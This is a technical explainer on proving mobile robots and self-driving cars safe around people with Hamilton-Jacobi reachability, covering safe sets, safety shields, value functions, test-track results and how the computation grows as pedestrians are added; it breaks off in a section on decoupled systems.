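# Proving a robot safe among several people: reachability, safe stopping, and what each extra person costs

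## What does it mean to prove that a robot is safe around people?

Safety verification for robots is a branch of control engineering that aims to prove mathematically that a machine will never enter certain situations, such as contact with a person. Engineers also test their robots, but a test covers only the encounters that occur in it, while a proof covers every encounter its assumptions allow, including a pedestrian turning round without looking. The problem of proving safety arises for delivery robots on pavements, transport robots in warehouses and self-driving cars, because nobody can know what the people around them will do next.

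### The robot, the pedestrian and the failure set

The smallest useful example has one wheeled robot and one pedestrian in a hall. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, work with such a scene. Its *state* is the list of numbers that fixes the situation at one moment: the robot's position and heading, and the person's position. A *control* is what an agent chooses. The robot chooses its speed and rate of turn, and the person chooses a direction to walk in. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and the two choices into the next state. In the notation of Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, the rule reads

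$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t),$$

where $x$ is the joint state of robot and human, $u^R$ the robot's control and $u^H$ the human's.

The *failure set* $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that must never occur. In the pedestrian example, these are the states in which the robot touches the pedestrian. A designer can also include other states. In Hu and colleagues' highway example, a state is a failure if the two cars are within 5.5 metres of each other lengthwise and 2 metres sideways, or if the robot's car has left the road.

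The difficulty is the robot's uncertainty about $u^H$, which is commonly described in one of two ways. The first is a set $\mathcal{U}^H$ of actions the person may take at any moment, with no indication of which are likely. For example, Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, lets a pedestrian crossing a road move at up to 0.75 m/s along one axis and 2 m/s along the other, and a Segway rider reach 8 m/s. The second is a probability distribution. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the person is walking to one of two goals, with a heading that scatters around the direction of the goal, and the robot revises its guess about the goal as it watches.

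A probability distribution gives sharper predictions than a set of possible movements, but the safety guarantee is only as good as the distribution. Hu and colleagues note that any probabilistic method can fail when a person does something the model rates as improbable. In one demonstration by Bansal and colleagues, for example, the person walks straight between the two modelled goals. A guarantee based on a set doesn't depend on how likely each movement is, but it no longer holds if the person moves in a way the set doesn't include.

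### Safe states and the shield

A robot can be some distance from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it because of its speed or orientation. Derajić (2026) treats this as central to robot safety in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. A robot driving at a wall with speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 1 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², that is half a metre. A robot 30 centimetres from the wall at that speed has not hit it yet, but no action can prevent the collision.

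The robot needs more room when a person may walk towards it. Suppose people in the hall walk at up to 1.5 m/s, and the robot is driving at 1 m/s towards someone directly ahead. In the worst case the person walks straight at the robot and the gap closes at 2.5 m/s. If the robot brakes and then reverses, at 1 m/s² throughout, it takes 2.5 seconds to match the person's speed, and the gap shrinks by $2.5^2/2$, or about 3.1 metres, in that time. From any larger gap the robot can avoid contact for as long as it has room to retreat. In general the gap must be at least $(v+w)^2/2a$, where $v$ is the robot's initial speed, $w$ is the person's top speed and $a$ is the robot's braking rate.

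This assumes that the robot can retreat at 1.5 m/s. If it cannot, a determined pedestrian will eventually catch it, however large the initial gap. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) found the same condition for cars in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. They could guarantee safety indefinitely only by assuming that the human's car was no faster or more capable than the robot's. Without that assumption, the guarantee holds only for a fixed period. An alternative is a weaker guarantee, which engineers call passive safety, that the robot will be at rest if contact occurs.

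The states from which the robot can hold out form a *safe set*, $\Omega$. It must lie entirely outside the failure set, and it must have a property called *controlled invariance*: the robot has a way of acting that keeps the state inside the set. Hu and colleagues state this for an uncertain human as follows. There is a policy $\pi^s$, a rule that assigns a robot action to every state, such that

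$$x_0 \in \Omega \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \in \Omega \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and every } u^H_t \in \mathcal{U}^H, \quad \text{with } u^R_t = \pi^s(x_t).$$

There must be *some* robot policy that works against *every* allowed human behaviour. Reversing the order, so that every human behaviour has some robot response, would give a much weaker requirement, because the robot could see the person's whole future path before choosing its own. It could then always go left around someone who was about to step right. A policy can react to where the person is now, because the person's position is part of the state, but not to where they will be.

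The person usually gets a small advantage. Under the standard rule, which Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, the person's strategy can depend on what the robot is doing at that instant but not on what it will do later. This is a cautious assumption, because real pedestrians do not respond instantly.

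Many sets satisfy the definition. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses a very simple one around fixed obstacles, the set of states in which the robot has stopped. The largest is the *maximal* safe set, $\Omega^*$, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe. Engineers can find it by treating the encounter as a game between the robot and a worst-case person.

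With a safe set and its policy in hand, a designer can build a *shield*, also called a safety filter. The shield sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. At each step the controller proposes an action $\tilde u$, and the shield outputs

$$u^R = \begin{cases} \tilde u & \text{if } f(x, \tilde u, u^H) \in \Omega \text{ for every } u^H \in \mathcal{U}^H, \\ \pi^s(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

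Suppose the controller in the hall makes a decision every tenth of a second and commands the robot to keep driving at 1 m/s. At a gap of 4 metres, the shield allows this because even the worst next step leaves 3.75 metres. At 3.3 metres, the worst next step would leave 3.05 metres, slightly less than the robot needs at that speed, so the shield brakes. It brakes even if the person is standing still, because it tests what they could do. At 2 metres, the safe set still contains speeds of up to half a metre per second, so the robot can creep closer instead of freezing.

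Suppose the state is in $\Omega$. If the shield passes the controller's action, the next state is also in $\Omega$, because the shield only passes actions that keep it there. If the shield substitutes $\pi^s$, the next state is in $\Omega$ by controlled invariance. The same argument applies at every later step, so the state never leaves $\Omega$. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose its action, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this independence as a defining feature of safety filters.

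This rule is the *least-restrictive* form of a shield, because it leaves the controller alone until the state is about to leave the safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call a filter "perfect" only if it uses $\Omega^*$ and intervenes only when an action would take the state out of that set. With a smaller set, the same rule is just as safe but also overrides some harmless actions.

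### Reasoning forwards and backwards

There are two ways to work out which states or places the robot should avoid. One is to compute the *forward reachable set*, which contains every place the person could be at a given later time, based on where they are now. For someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction, this set is a disc with a radius of 4.5 metres after three seconds and 15 metres after ten. The robot looks for a path that stays out of the growing disc.

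*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the *backward reachable tube* as the set of states from which the system will inevitably enter the failure set within a time horizon, whatever the control, under some worst-case disturbance. Here the failure set is a collision and the disturbance is the pedestrian's motion. In the head-on case, for a long enough horizon, the tube consists of the gaps below $(v+w)^2/2a$. States outside the tube are safe for that horizon, and if the tube stops growing as the horizon lengthens, the states still outside it form the maximal safe set.

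The two methods give different answers when a robot has to cross a hall 20 metres wide with a pedestrian in the middle. At 1 m/s the crossing takes 20 seconds, by which time the forward set is a disc with a radius of 30 metres that covers the hall, so no plan for the complete crossing avoids it. But the backward tube extends only 3.1 metres from the pedestrian at that speed, so a robot that starts 10 metres away can safely set off. It can then see where the person goes and turn or retreat if they come close. According to Leung and colleagues, the forward method is too cautious because it ignores this ability to react and checks a fixed plan against everything the person might do later.

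Engineers who use forward sets therefore keep the horizon short and recompute often. This helps, but Leung and colleagues point out that safety then depends on how quickly the planner can find a new path, whereas a stored backward solution gives an evasive action for any state almost at once. One advantage of the forward set is that it can be computed for the person alone, while the backward tube needs the joint state of everyone involved.

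### What the proof leaves out

A safety proof is about a model, and whether it holds for the robot depends on how well the model matches the robot. Leung and colleagues tested a full-size experimental car with a reachability-based safety controller against a virtual car that a human steered with a joystick. They tracked the worst-case separation in metres, which is negative if the other car could force a collision. In theory the controller should have kept this number above zero. In the trials it sometimes fell below, in one case from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, although the car still swerved clear. They attribute this mainly to their model, which allowed the steering angle to change instantly, while the real steering needs about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

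Sensing is another gap. Bansal and colleagues make the common simplifying assumption that the robot always knows its own state and the person's accurately. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a working filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. When the distance between robot and person is shrinking at 2.5 m/s, a delay of a fifth of a second alone makes a measurement wrong by half a metre.

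People can also act in ways the model assumes are impossible. Hu tested a filter that infers what kind of road user the other person is from their behavior and narrows the bounds on their actions accordingly. In 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause trouble, the opponent acted outside the inferred bounds, and 338 of those encounters (71 percent) ended in failure. The other 19,525 encounters had 100 failures (about half a percent), which occurred because the filter uses a neural network that only approximates the safe set. The figures come from one simulated road crossing, but they show how much safety depends on the bounds. Widening the bounds to cover everyone has a different drawback.

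### Conservativeness

*Conservativeness* is the amount of safe behaviour that a method forbids because it cannot show that the behaviour is safe. The most direct measure is the share of safe states that the method rejects. Suppose a designer replaces the exact calculation for the hall with a rule that the robot must stay 5 metres from anyone ahead. At 1 m/s, every gap above 3.1 metres is safe. Among gaps of up to 10 metres, the rule therefore rejects about 27 percent of the safe ones.

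That calculation needs the maximal safe set, which is rarely available for realistic problems, so researchers use substitutes. Park and colleagues' filter samples possible continuations of a proposed action. They call the filter $\epsilon$-restrictive if it intervenes only when the chance of drawing a safe continuation is at most $\epsilon$. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, count how many safe actions each filter refuses. They simulated a ball in a maze with a movable block and labelled each recorded action as safe if the ball could take it and then brake without contact.

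The other measure is the shield's effect on the robot's task, meaning how much longer the task takes or how often the robot finishes it. Two filters can score similarly on the first measure and very differently on the second, as the maze results show. Mootz and colleagues tuned all their filters to let through about 2 percent of hazardous actions. A filter with complete information about the scene refused 26 percent of the safe actions, and the ball reached 74 percent of the reachable goals. A filter that used a compressed version of the camera image, in which the block had been lost, refused 30 percent of the safe actions, but the ball reached only 39 percent of the goals. The refusal rates were measured on random actions, and a planner heading for a goal chooses different ones, so the effect on the task probably depends a good deal on which actions the filter refuses.

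A more cautious safety filter is not always safer when it relies on approximation. In Hu's road-crossing example, a filter that always assumed the widest bounds finished the task within ten seconds in 37.6 percent of 1,000 trials and stayed safe in 77.7 percent. The filter that narrowed its bounds finished in time in 99.8 percent and stayed safe in 94.3 percent. Both used neural networks, and the first had in effect learned a poor solution to a harder problem.

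Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never fails. A robot that learns its task behind such a filter can do as well as one that had the safety rules built into its training. Because the comparison is with other safe policies, the filter does not remove any caution that comes from the bounds on human behaviour. The theorem also requires the maximal safe set. Hu and colleagues note that their definitions extend to several people if $x^H$ and $u^H$ stand for everyone's states and actions together, but that the computation grows exponentially.

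## How is a robot shielded against one uncertain person?

For one robot and one person, engineers can calculate the maximal safe set with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one. A robot that can avoid the worst possible opponent can also avoid anyone else who moves within the same limits. The method is named after a type of equation that Hamilton and Jacobi developed for mechanics and that Rufus Isaacs later extended to games of pursuit.

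### The value of the game

Whether a collision happens is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to calculate with. The standard solution, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain in a tutorial, is to ask how close the two come instead. The designer chooses a margin function $\ell(x)$ that is zero or negative in the failure set and positive everywhere else. For a robot and a pedestrian, $\ell$ can be the free space between them in metres. The score of an encounter that runs from time $t$ to time $T$ is the smallest margin that occurs in it, and the *value function* is the score when both sides play as well as they can:

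$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{u^R(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(x(\tau)).$$

Here $u^R(\cdot)$ is the robot's control over the whole period, and $\gamma$ is the person's strategy, a rule that chooses the person's next action based on what the robot has done so far. The robot maximises the score (sup) and the person minimises it (inf). If $V$ is 0.8, the robot can keep at least 0.8 metres of free space whatever the person does. A negative $V$ means the person can force a collision, and the states with $V \le 0$ make up the backward reachable tube.

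In the head-on encounter in the hall, the robot needs a gap of at least $(v+w)^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed, $w$ the person's top speed and $a$ its braking rate. Over a long period, $V$ is the difference between the actual gap $g$ and that minimum:

$$V = g - \frac{(v+w)^2}{2a}.$$

$V$ is about 0.9 metres at a gap of 4 metres and a speed of 1 m/s, using the earlier figures of 1.5 m/s for the person and 1 m/s² for the robot.

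In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) explain why the person's strategy $\gamma$ can use the robot's present action but not its future ones. If both sides had to fix their whole motion in advance, the game would not describe a robot that reacts to what it sees. If the person knew the robot's future actions, the game would be too pessimistic. The most realistic rule would let both sides react only to the current state, but it is harder to turn into an equation. Mitchell and colleagues therefore let the person see the robot's present action as well, which can only lower the value and so never makes the unsafe set too small. Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab points out that this advantage disappears when the two sides' actions enter the dynamics in separate terms, as they usually do for a robot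 and a pedestrian, because each controls only their own movement.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Nobody can compare every possible motion of the robot with every possible response, but it is possible to work backwards in short steps. At time $T$ the game is over, so $V$ equals $\ell$. One step of length $\Delta$ before any later time, the worst margin is either the present one or the worst one still to come:

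$$V(x,t) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u^R}\min_{u^H} V\big(x + f(x,u^R,u^H)\,\Delta,\ t+\Delta\big)\Big\}.$$

The dynamics $f$ now give the state's rate of change, not the next state. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses a step-by-step equation of this kind for a robot arm and a human arm that share a table, and adds a term for reaching a goal.

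As the steps become shorter, the rule turns into the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*. In the form that Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give, it reads

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x,t),\ \ \ell(x) - V(x,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x),$$

$$H(x,t) = \max_{u^R}\min_{u^H}\ \nabla V(x,t)\cdot f(x,u^R,u^H).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the rate at which $V$ changes with each state variable. Its product with $f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the state moves. The *Hamiltonian*, $H$, is that rate when the robot chooses its best action and the person chooses the most harmful one. The term $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which $V$ changes over time with the state held fixed, since the person has less time left to cause harm.

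The smaller of the two terms in the first line must be zero, so neither can be negative. Because $\ell - V$ is never negative, the worst margin over the whole period cannot be better than the present one. Where $V$ is smaller than $\ell$, the closest approach is still to come, and the first term must be zero, which means the value stays constant under best play until that moment. Where $V$ equals $\ell$, the robot and the person are already as close as they will get, and the first term can be positive.

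Without the term $\ell - V$, the equation would give only the margin at time $T$. A robot that drove through the person and out the other side by time $T$ would then count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues ruled this out in their proof by letting the person freeze the game at any moment. The person can then win by freezing it at the moment of contact.

The formula for the hall passes this test. The gap shrinks at the rate $v + u^H$, where $u^H$ is the person's walking speed towards the robot, and the robot's speed changes at the rate $u^R$. The gradient of $V$ is 1 for the gap and $-(v+w)/a$ for the speed, so

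$$\nabla V \cdot f = -(v+u^H) - \frac{v+w}{a}\,u^R.$$

The person minimizes this by walking forwards at full speed, $u^H = w$, and the robot maximizes it by braking fully, $u^R = -a$. The result is $-(v+w) + (v+w) = 0$, as the equation requires.

### Evasive control from the gradient

The same calculation has also produced the evasive action. In general it is the control that achieves the maximum in the Hamiltonian:

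$$u^{R*}(x) = \arg\max_{u^R}\min_{u^H}\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u^R,u^H).$$

$V$ already accounts for future paths, so the robot only has to find the action that raises $V$ fastest, or lowers it least, against the worst response. In the hall, the number that multiplies $u^R$ is negative, so the robot brakes.

When the control enters the dynamics linearly, as it does here, the best action is always at one of its limits. This is called *bang-bang* control. It suits an emergency, but a robot that switches to it whenever $V$ gets low will brake and swerve violently, often harder than necessary.

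### Two vehicles in three variables

The head-on encounter has only two state variables. Two vehicles on a plane have six, because each has a position and a heading. Suppose that each vehicle $i$ drives at a constant speed $v_i$ and controls only its turn rate $\omega_i$, up to a limit $\bar\omega$:

$$\dot p_x^i = v_i\cos\theta^i, \qquad \dot p_y^i = v_i\sin\theta^i, \qquad \dot\theta^i = \omega_i, \qquad i \in \{R, H\}.$$

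A collision depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other, so the designer can describe the scene from the robot's seat. With $\Delta_x = p_x^H - p_x^R$ and $\Delta_y = p_y^H - p_y^R$, the new variables are

$$x_1 = \Delta_x\cos\theta^R + \Delta_y\sin\theta^R, \qquad x_2 = -\Delta_x\sin\theta^R + \Delta_y\cos\theta^R, \qquad x_3 = \theta^H - \theta^R.$$

The other vehicle is $x_1$ metres ahead of the robot and $x_2$ metres to its left, and $x_3$ is the difference between their headings. Differentiating these and substituting the equations of motion gives

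$$\dot x_1 = -v_R + v_H\cos x_3 + \omega_R x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = v_H\sin x_3 - \omega_R x_1, \qquad \dot x_3 = \omega_H - \omega_R.$$

The equations don't contain the absolute positions and headings, so three variables are enough to describe the game. The terms with $\omega_R x_2$ and $\omega_R x_1$ appear because everything around the robot swings to the right in its view when it turns left.

Writing $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the components of $\nabla V$ and collecting the turn rates gives the Hamiltonian

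$$H = p_1(v_H\cos x_3 - v_R) + p_2 v_H\sin x_3 + \bar\omega\,|p_1x_2 - p_2x_1 - p_3| - \bar\omega\,|p_3|.$$

The robot's turn rate multiplies $p_1x_2 - p_2x_1 - p_3$. The robot should turn as sharply as it can, left if this number is positive and right if it is negative. When the vehicles approach exactly head-on, left and right are equally good. At such states the value function can have a crease, where its gradient is undefined, so the theory uses a generalised solution called the *viscosity solution*.

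Reducing the game from six variables to three saves a great deal of computation. *ConDR* (2026), which tests a neural method for reachability, includes both forms of the game. The reference solution for both comes from solving the three-variable form on a grid with 81 points per variable, or about 530,000 points in all. A six-variable grid at the same resolution would need about 280 billion points.

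Relative coordinates remove three variables because nothing in the problem depends on where in the plane the encounter takes place. A wall would bring some of the absolute variables back. With more people, the change of coordinates still removes only three variables, while each person adds new ones.

### Calculating in advance and looking up

For most systems no formula for $V$ exists, so a computer calculates it on a grid of states. It sets $V = \ell$ at every grid point and then applies the equation backwards in small time steps. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) explains that when $V$ stops changing, the states with $V \le 0$ are the tube for an unlimited horizon. The robot stores the finished table and, while driving, interpolates between grid points to get $V$ and its gradient at the current state.

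The table is an approximation. Mitchell and colleagues checked theirs for the two-vehicle game against about 240,000 analytically calculated points on the tube's boundary. The average error was below 3 percent of a grid cell's width, and the largest was about one cell. The error can go either way, so some states that the table shows as safe may be slightly unsafe. A robot that relies on such a table should therefore leave a buffer by acting before $V$ reaches zero.

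They also tried the method on air traffic, using stored tables for aircraft with different speeds and turn rates. For each pair of aircraft, they played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the threat. In about 1,600 examples with data from the control centre in Oakland, California, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

A stored table goes out of date when its assumptions change, for example when the robot meets a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. For small problems, the robot can now recalculate the table while driving. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved the two-vehicle game in about 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, with 51 grid points per variable. A four-variable pursuit game took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, but 220 milliseconds with 51. They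 consider four variables the practical limit for this approach, because the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### A full-size car on a test track

Leung and colleagues applied the game to a real car, which they modelled with six state variables (two for position, plus heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn). They modelled the human's car with four (two for position, plus heading and speed). Using relative position and heading reduced the ten variables to seven. The speeds could not be merged into a single relative speed because each car's dynamics depend on its own speed.

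The calculation used a grid of 13 × 13 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, almost 10 million points, and took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. Even so, neighbouring grid points were 2.5 metres apart lengthwise and 0.8 metres sideways. The margin $\ell$ was the distance between the outlines of the two cars, or the depth of overlap if they collided.

Earlier systems had mostly used $V$ as a switch, handing control to the evasive action $u^{R*}$ when $V$ became small. Leung and colleagues noticed that near the edge of the safe set there is usually more than one safe action. Their controller therefore works with the complete set of actions under which $V$ does not fall, even against the worst human response:

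$$\mathcal{U}^R_{\text{safe}}(x) = \Big\{u^R : \min_{u^H}\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u^R,u^H) \ge 0\Big\}.$$

A planner proposes a path about three times a second, using a probabilistic model of the other driver. A hundred times a second, a tracking controller solves an optimisation problem to find the steering and drive force that follow the path most closely. When $V$ falls to 0.05 or below, the controller restricts this search to actions in $\mathcal{U}^R_{\text{safe}}$, so the car follows the path as closely as safety allows.

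Two compromises made this fast enough. The solver accepts only linear constraints, so the controller replaces the set with a straight-line approximation around the current steering and force. The solver can also violate the constraint at a high penalty, so that it always finds an answer. Either compromise could let the car take an action outside the set, which the theory rules out.

The car, X1, weighs almost two tonnes and takes its steering, drive and brake commands electronically. In the test, two cars side by side had to swap lanes within a short distance, as they might where a slip road joins a motorway. For safety, the researchers reduced the average speed from about 28 m/s to about 8 m/s. In most trials the other car was virtual, and its driver sometimes swerved blindly towards X1.

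Leung and colleagues compared three controllers. The first only tracked the planned path and did not react when the other car cut in. The switching controller made a large swerve out of its lane. Their own constrained controller braked and made a smaller swerve. They measured safety by how far and for how long $V$ was negative, and efficiency by the acceleration passengers would feel. The constrained controller was almost as safe as the switching controller and almost as efficient as the tracking controller.

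They also simulated a simpler method that assumes the other driver will keep the same speed and direction. When the other car curved into X1's lane, the simpler method led to a collision, while the reachability constraint kept X1 clear. A separate limit on X1's path kept it off a roadside wall.

The wall was added to the tests because X1 had swerved completely out of its lanes in some of the faster trials. One way to include it was to calculate a second value function for only the car and the wall, which took 40 minutes. The simulated car then did not react to the wall until the last moment, when it braked almost to a standstill and turned the wheel as far as it would go. Giving the tracking controller the wall's position as an ordinary limit on its path worked better, because the controller could then plan ahead. Since the wall does not move, there was no need to model it as an opponent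 in a game.

In a final set of trials, a real one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car replaced the virtual one. X1 tracked it with laser scanners at an average speed of about 4 m/s. It swerved gently when the small car nudged towards it, but $V$ dipped briefly below zero, as it had in the virtual trials.

A larger buffer would not have solved this problem. The cars start side by side, where $V$ is only about 0.5. A buffer large enough to give the slow steering time to respond would exceed that value, and X1 could then not swap lanes even if the other driver was careful. The model was also too cautious because it assumed the other car could change the curvature of its path instantly, so a driver who stayed in lane but slightly off-centre could make X1 swerve. Modelling the steering of both cars properly would take eight or nine state variables, which Leung and colleagues thought might be too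 many for the computation to be feasible, even in advance.

### A person who is faster than the robot

Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction so that the tube would stop growing. Many robots have no such parity with the people around them. Suppose a robot can drive at 1 m/s in any direction and a person can walk at 1.5 m/s and turn on the spot. In open space the person can always walk straight at the robot, and the gap then shrinks by at least half a metre every second, whatever the robot does. From 10 metres away, the person reaches it within 20 seconds. In general, a person with top speed $w$ catches a robot with top speed $v_{\max} < w$ from a distance $d$ within $d/(w - v_{\max})$ seconds. Every distance is finite, so over an unlimited horizon every state is unsafe, the safe set is empty and a shield has nothing to work with. (A fast pursuer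 that turns slowly, such as a car chasing someone on foot, does not always win.)

Designers can limit the horizon. If the robot in the hall can retreat at only 1 m/s and is initially driving towards the person at 1 m/s, it needs a gap of 4.5 metres to be safe for 5 seconds and 32 metres to be safe for a minute. Leung and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the interaction. However, a state that is safe for the next 5 seconds can lead to one that is safe for only 4, so the shield cannot renew the guarantee at every step as it can with a controlled-invariant set.

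Another option is to use a smaller failure set, as in passive safety, which counts contact as a failure only if the robot is moving. At 1 m/s the robot needs one second and half a metre to stop, and the person covers 1.5 metres in that time, so a gap of 2 metres is enough. The guarantee holds over any horizon because a stationary robot cannot fail by this definition, but it allows a person to walk into the robot once it has stopped. Leung and colleagues propose grading collisions by severity, for instance by kinetic energy. A robot that cannot rule out a collision would then choose a slow or glancing one.

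The designer can also assume less hostile behaviour. Pandya and colleagues do this by limiting the person's actions to those with a high enough probability under a prediction model. This shrinks the tube, but the proof no longer covers a person who acts outside those limits.

### The exact guarantee

If $V$ has stopped changing and is positive at the current state, the shielded robot never enters the failure set, however the person moves, as long as $u^H_t \in \mathcal{U}^H$ at all times. If $V$ was computed over a finite horizon, this guarantee holds until the horizon ends. It involves no probabilities, and it holds even if the person is careless or hostile and reacts instantly to the robot. The guarantee requires that the dynamics match the real robot, that the robot knows the current state, that the numerical error in $V$ is smaller than the buffer, and that the robot carries out the evasive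 action when the shield triggers it.

The value has to be strictly positive. The 2005 theorem by Mitchell and colleagues classes every state with $V = 0$ as unsafe, but Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that this holds only if the velocities the opponent can cause form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible velocities is also possible. In their counterexample, the opponent must always push left or right at full strength, and the controller escapes from some states whose value is zero. The correction has little practical effect, since states with positive values are safe either way and a pedestrian can usually walk at any speed up to the maximum.

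When the value is positive, a least-restrictive shield guarantees only that there will be no contact. At $V = 0.9$, the robot could keep 0.9 metres away if it began to evade at once, but the shield lets the ordinary controller use up that margin before it intervenes.

The guarantee covers only the one person included in the calculation of $V$. The evasive action is the best response to that person alone, so a swerve that avoids one pedestrian can take the robot into the path of another. To rule this out with the same method, the designer has to put both pedestrians into the state and solve the game again.

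## How fast does the computation grow when people are added?

Each person added to the game multiplies the size of the table that stores the value function by the same large factor. This growth is the main obstacle to adding a second pedestrian. The theory stays the same, because the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation works for any number of variables.

### The joint game

For a robot and $N$ people, the designer stacks everyone's state into one list, $x = (x^R, x^1, \dots, x^N)$. The people's actions form another list, $u^H = (u^1, \dots, u^N)$, in which each person $i$ may choose anything in their own set $\mathcal{U}^i$. The robot fails if it touches anyone, so the failure set is a union, and the margin is the distance to the closest person:

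$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{F}_N, \qquad \ell(x) = \min_i\, \ell_i(x^R, x^i).$$

In this *joint game*, a single opponent chooses the actions of all the people. Each person controls only their own movement, so the Hamiltonian is a sum:

$$H = \max_{u^R}\, \nabla_R V\cdot f^R(x^R,u^R) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \min_{u^i}\, \nabla_i V\cdot f^i(x^i,u^i),$$

where $\nabla_R V$ and $\nabla_i V$ are the parts of the gradient that belong to the robot and to person $i$. At any one state, an extra person therefore adds only one more term to calculate.

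Treating the people as one coordinated opponent is sound because the opponent can choose any movements the real people might make, as long as each person stays within their own limits. This holds whether the people ignore each other, copy each other or conspire.

The joint game makes the robot more cautious. The opponent can close in on the robot from both sides, or use one person to block the exit while another approaches. It can also walk people through each other, since only contact with the robot counts as a failure. In every state ruled unsafe, some permitted combination of movements leads to contact, but many of those combinations would hardly ever occur in a real crowd.

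### A million times more grid points per person

A grid with $k$ points per variable and $n$ variables has $k^n$ points. In the two-vehicle game, three variables describe the other vehicle's relative position and heading, and each further person who moves like a vehicle adds three more. The simplest possible model has only two variables per person, for relative position, and assumes that everyone can change speed and direction instantly. With 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per point, the two models need the following:

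| People | Three variables each | Memory | Two variables each | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^6$ points | 4 MB | $10^4$ points | 40 kB |
| 2 | $10^{12}$ points | 4 TB | $10^8$ points | 400 MB |
| 3 | $10^{18}$ points | 4 exabytes | $10^{12}$ points | 4 TB |
| 4 | $10^{24}$ points | 4 million exabytes | $10^{16}$ points | 40,000 TB |

The simplest model can handle one more person before the computation becomes too large. Walls in the hall remove part of that advantage, because the state must then include the robot's own position again. If the robot needs time to brake, the state must also include its velocity, but only once, however many people there are. If all the people have the same limits, they are interchangeable, and the table has to cover each arrangement only once. For three people this divides the table's size by six, which makes little difference when the table has $10^{18}$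 points.

The figures are for one copy of $V$. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a stored control law, obstacles and extra time layers take additional memory. The time layers matter when people are faster than the robot, because the guarantee then has a limited horizon and $V$ depends on the time remaining. The calculation also needs working memory. *OptimizedDP* (2022), which describes a software library for such problems, reports that an earlier program kept its intermediate results in arrays as large as the grid, and these could fill the memory on their own. The library avoids this by computing each new value directly.

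Computing time grows at least as fast as memory. Weekly and Bayen solved the three-variable game with 101 points per variable in about a tenth of a second on a graphics card. At the same speed per grid point, two people would take more than a day and three people about 3,000 years, even with unlimited memory. The true times would be longer, because each variable adds work at every point and also shortens the time step. *OptimizedDP* uses the step

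$$\Delta t = \Big(\sum_{d} \frac{\alpha_d}{\Delta z_d}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\Delta z_d$ is the grid spacing in variable $d$ and $\alpha_d$ is the highest speed at which the state can move along it. Every person adds terms to the sum.

A coarser grid uses less memory but makes the shield more cautious or less reliable. Suppose the table must fit on a graphics card with 20 GB of memory and cover an area 20 metres across. In the three-variable model, a table for two people can have 41 points per variable, spaced half a metre apart in position. A table for three people can have only 11, spaced 2 metres apart in position and 33 degrees apart in heading. When Mitchell and colleagues checked their two-vehicle table, the largest error was about one grid cell. In the three-person table, an error of one cell would be 2 metres, and the robot would need a buffer of the same size.

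### Games that split exactly

Some large games can be split into smaller independent ones. If two robots work in separate warehouse aisles, each with one person, the joint table for both encounters has $10^{12}$ entries. The same information fits in two tables of a million entries each, because nothing that happens in one aisle affects the other.

Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, call a system *decoupled* if each part has its own state, its own control and its own disturbance:

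$$\dot x_i = f_i(x_i, u_i, d_i).$$

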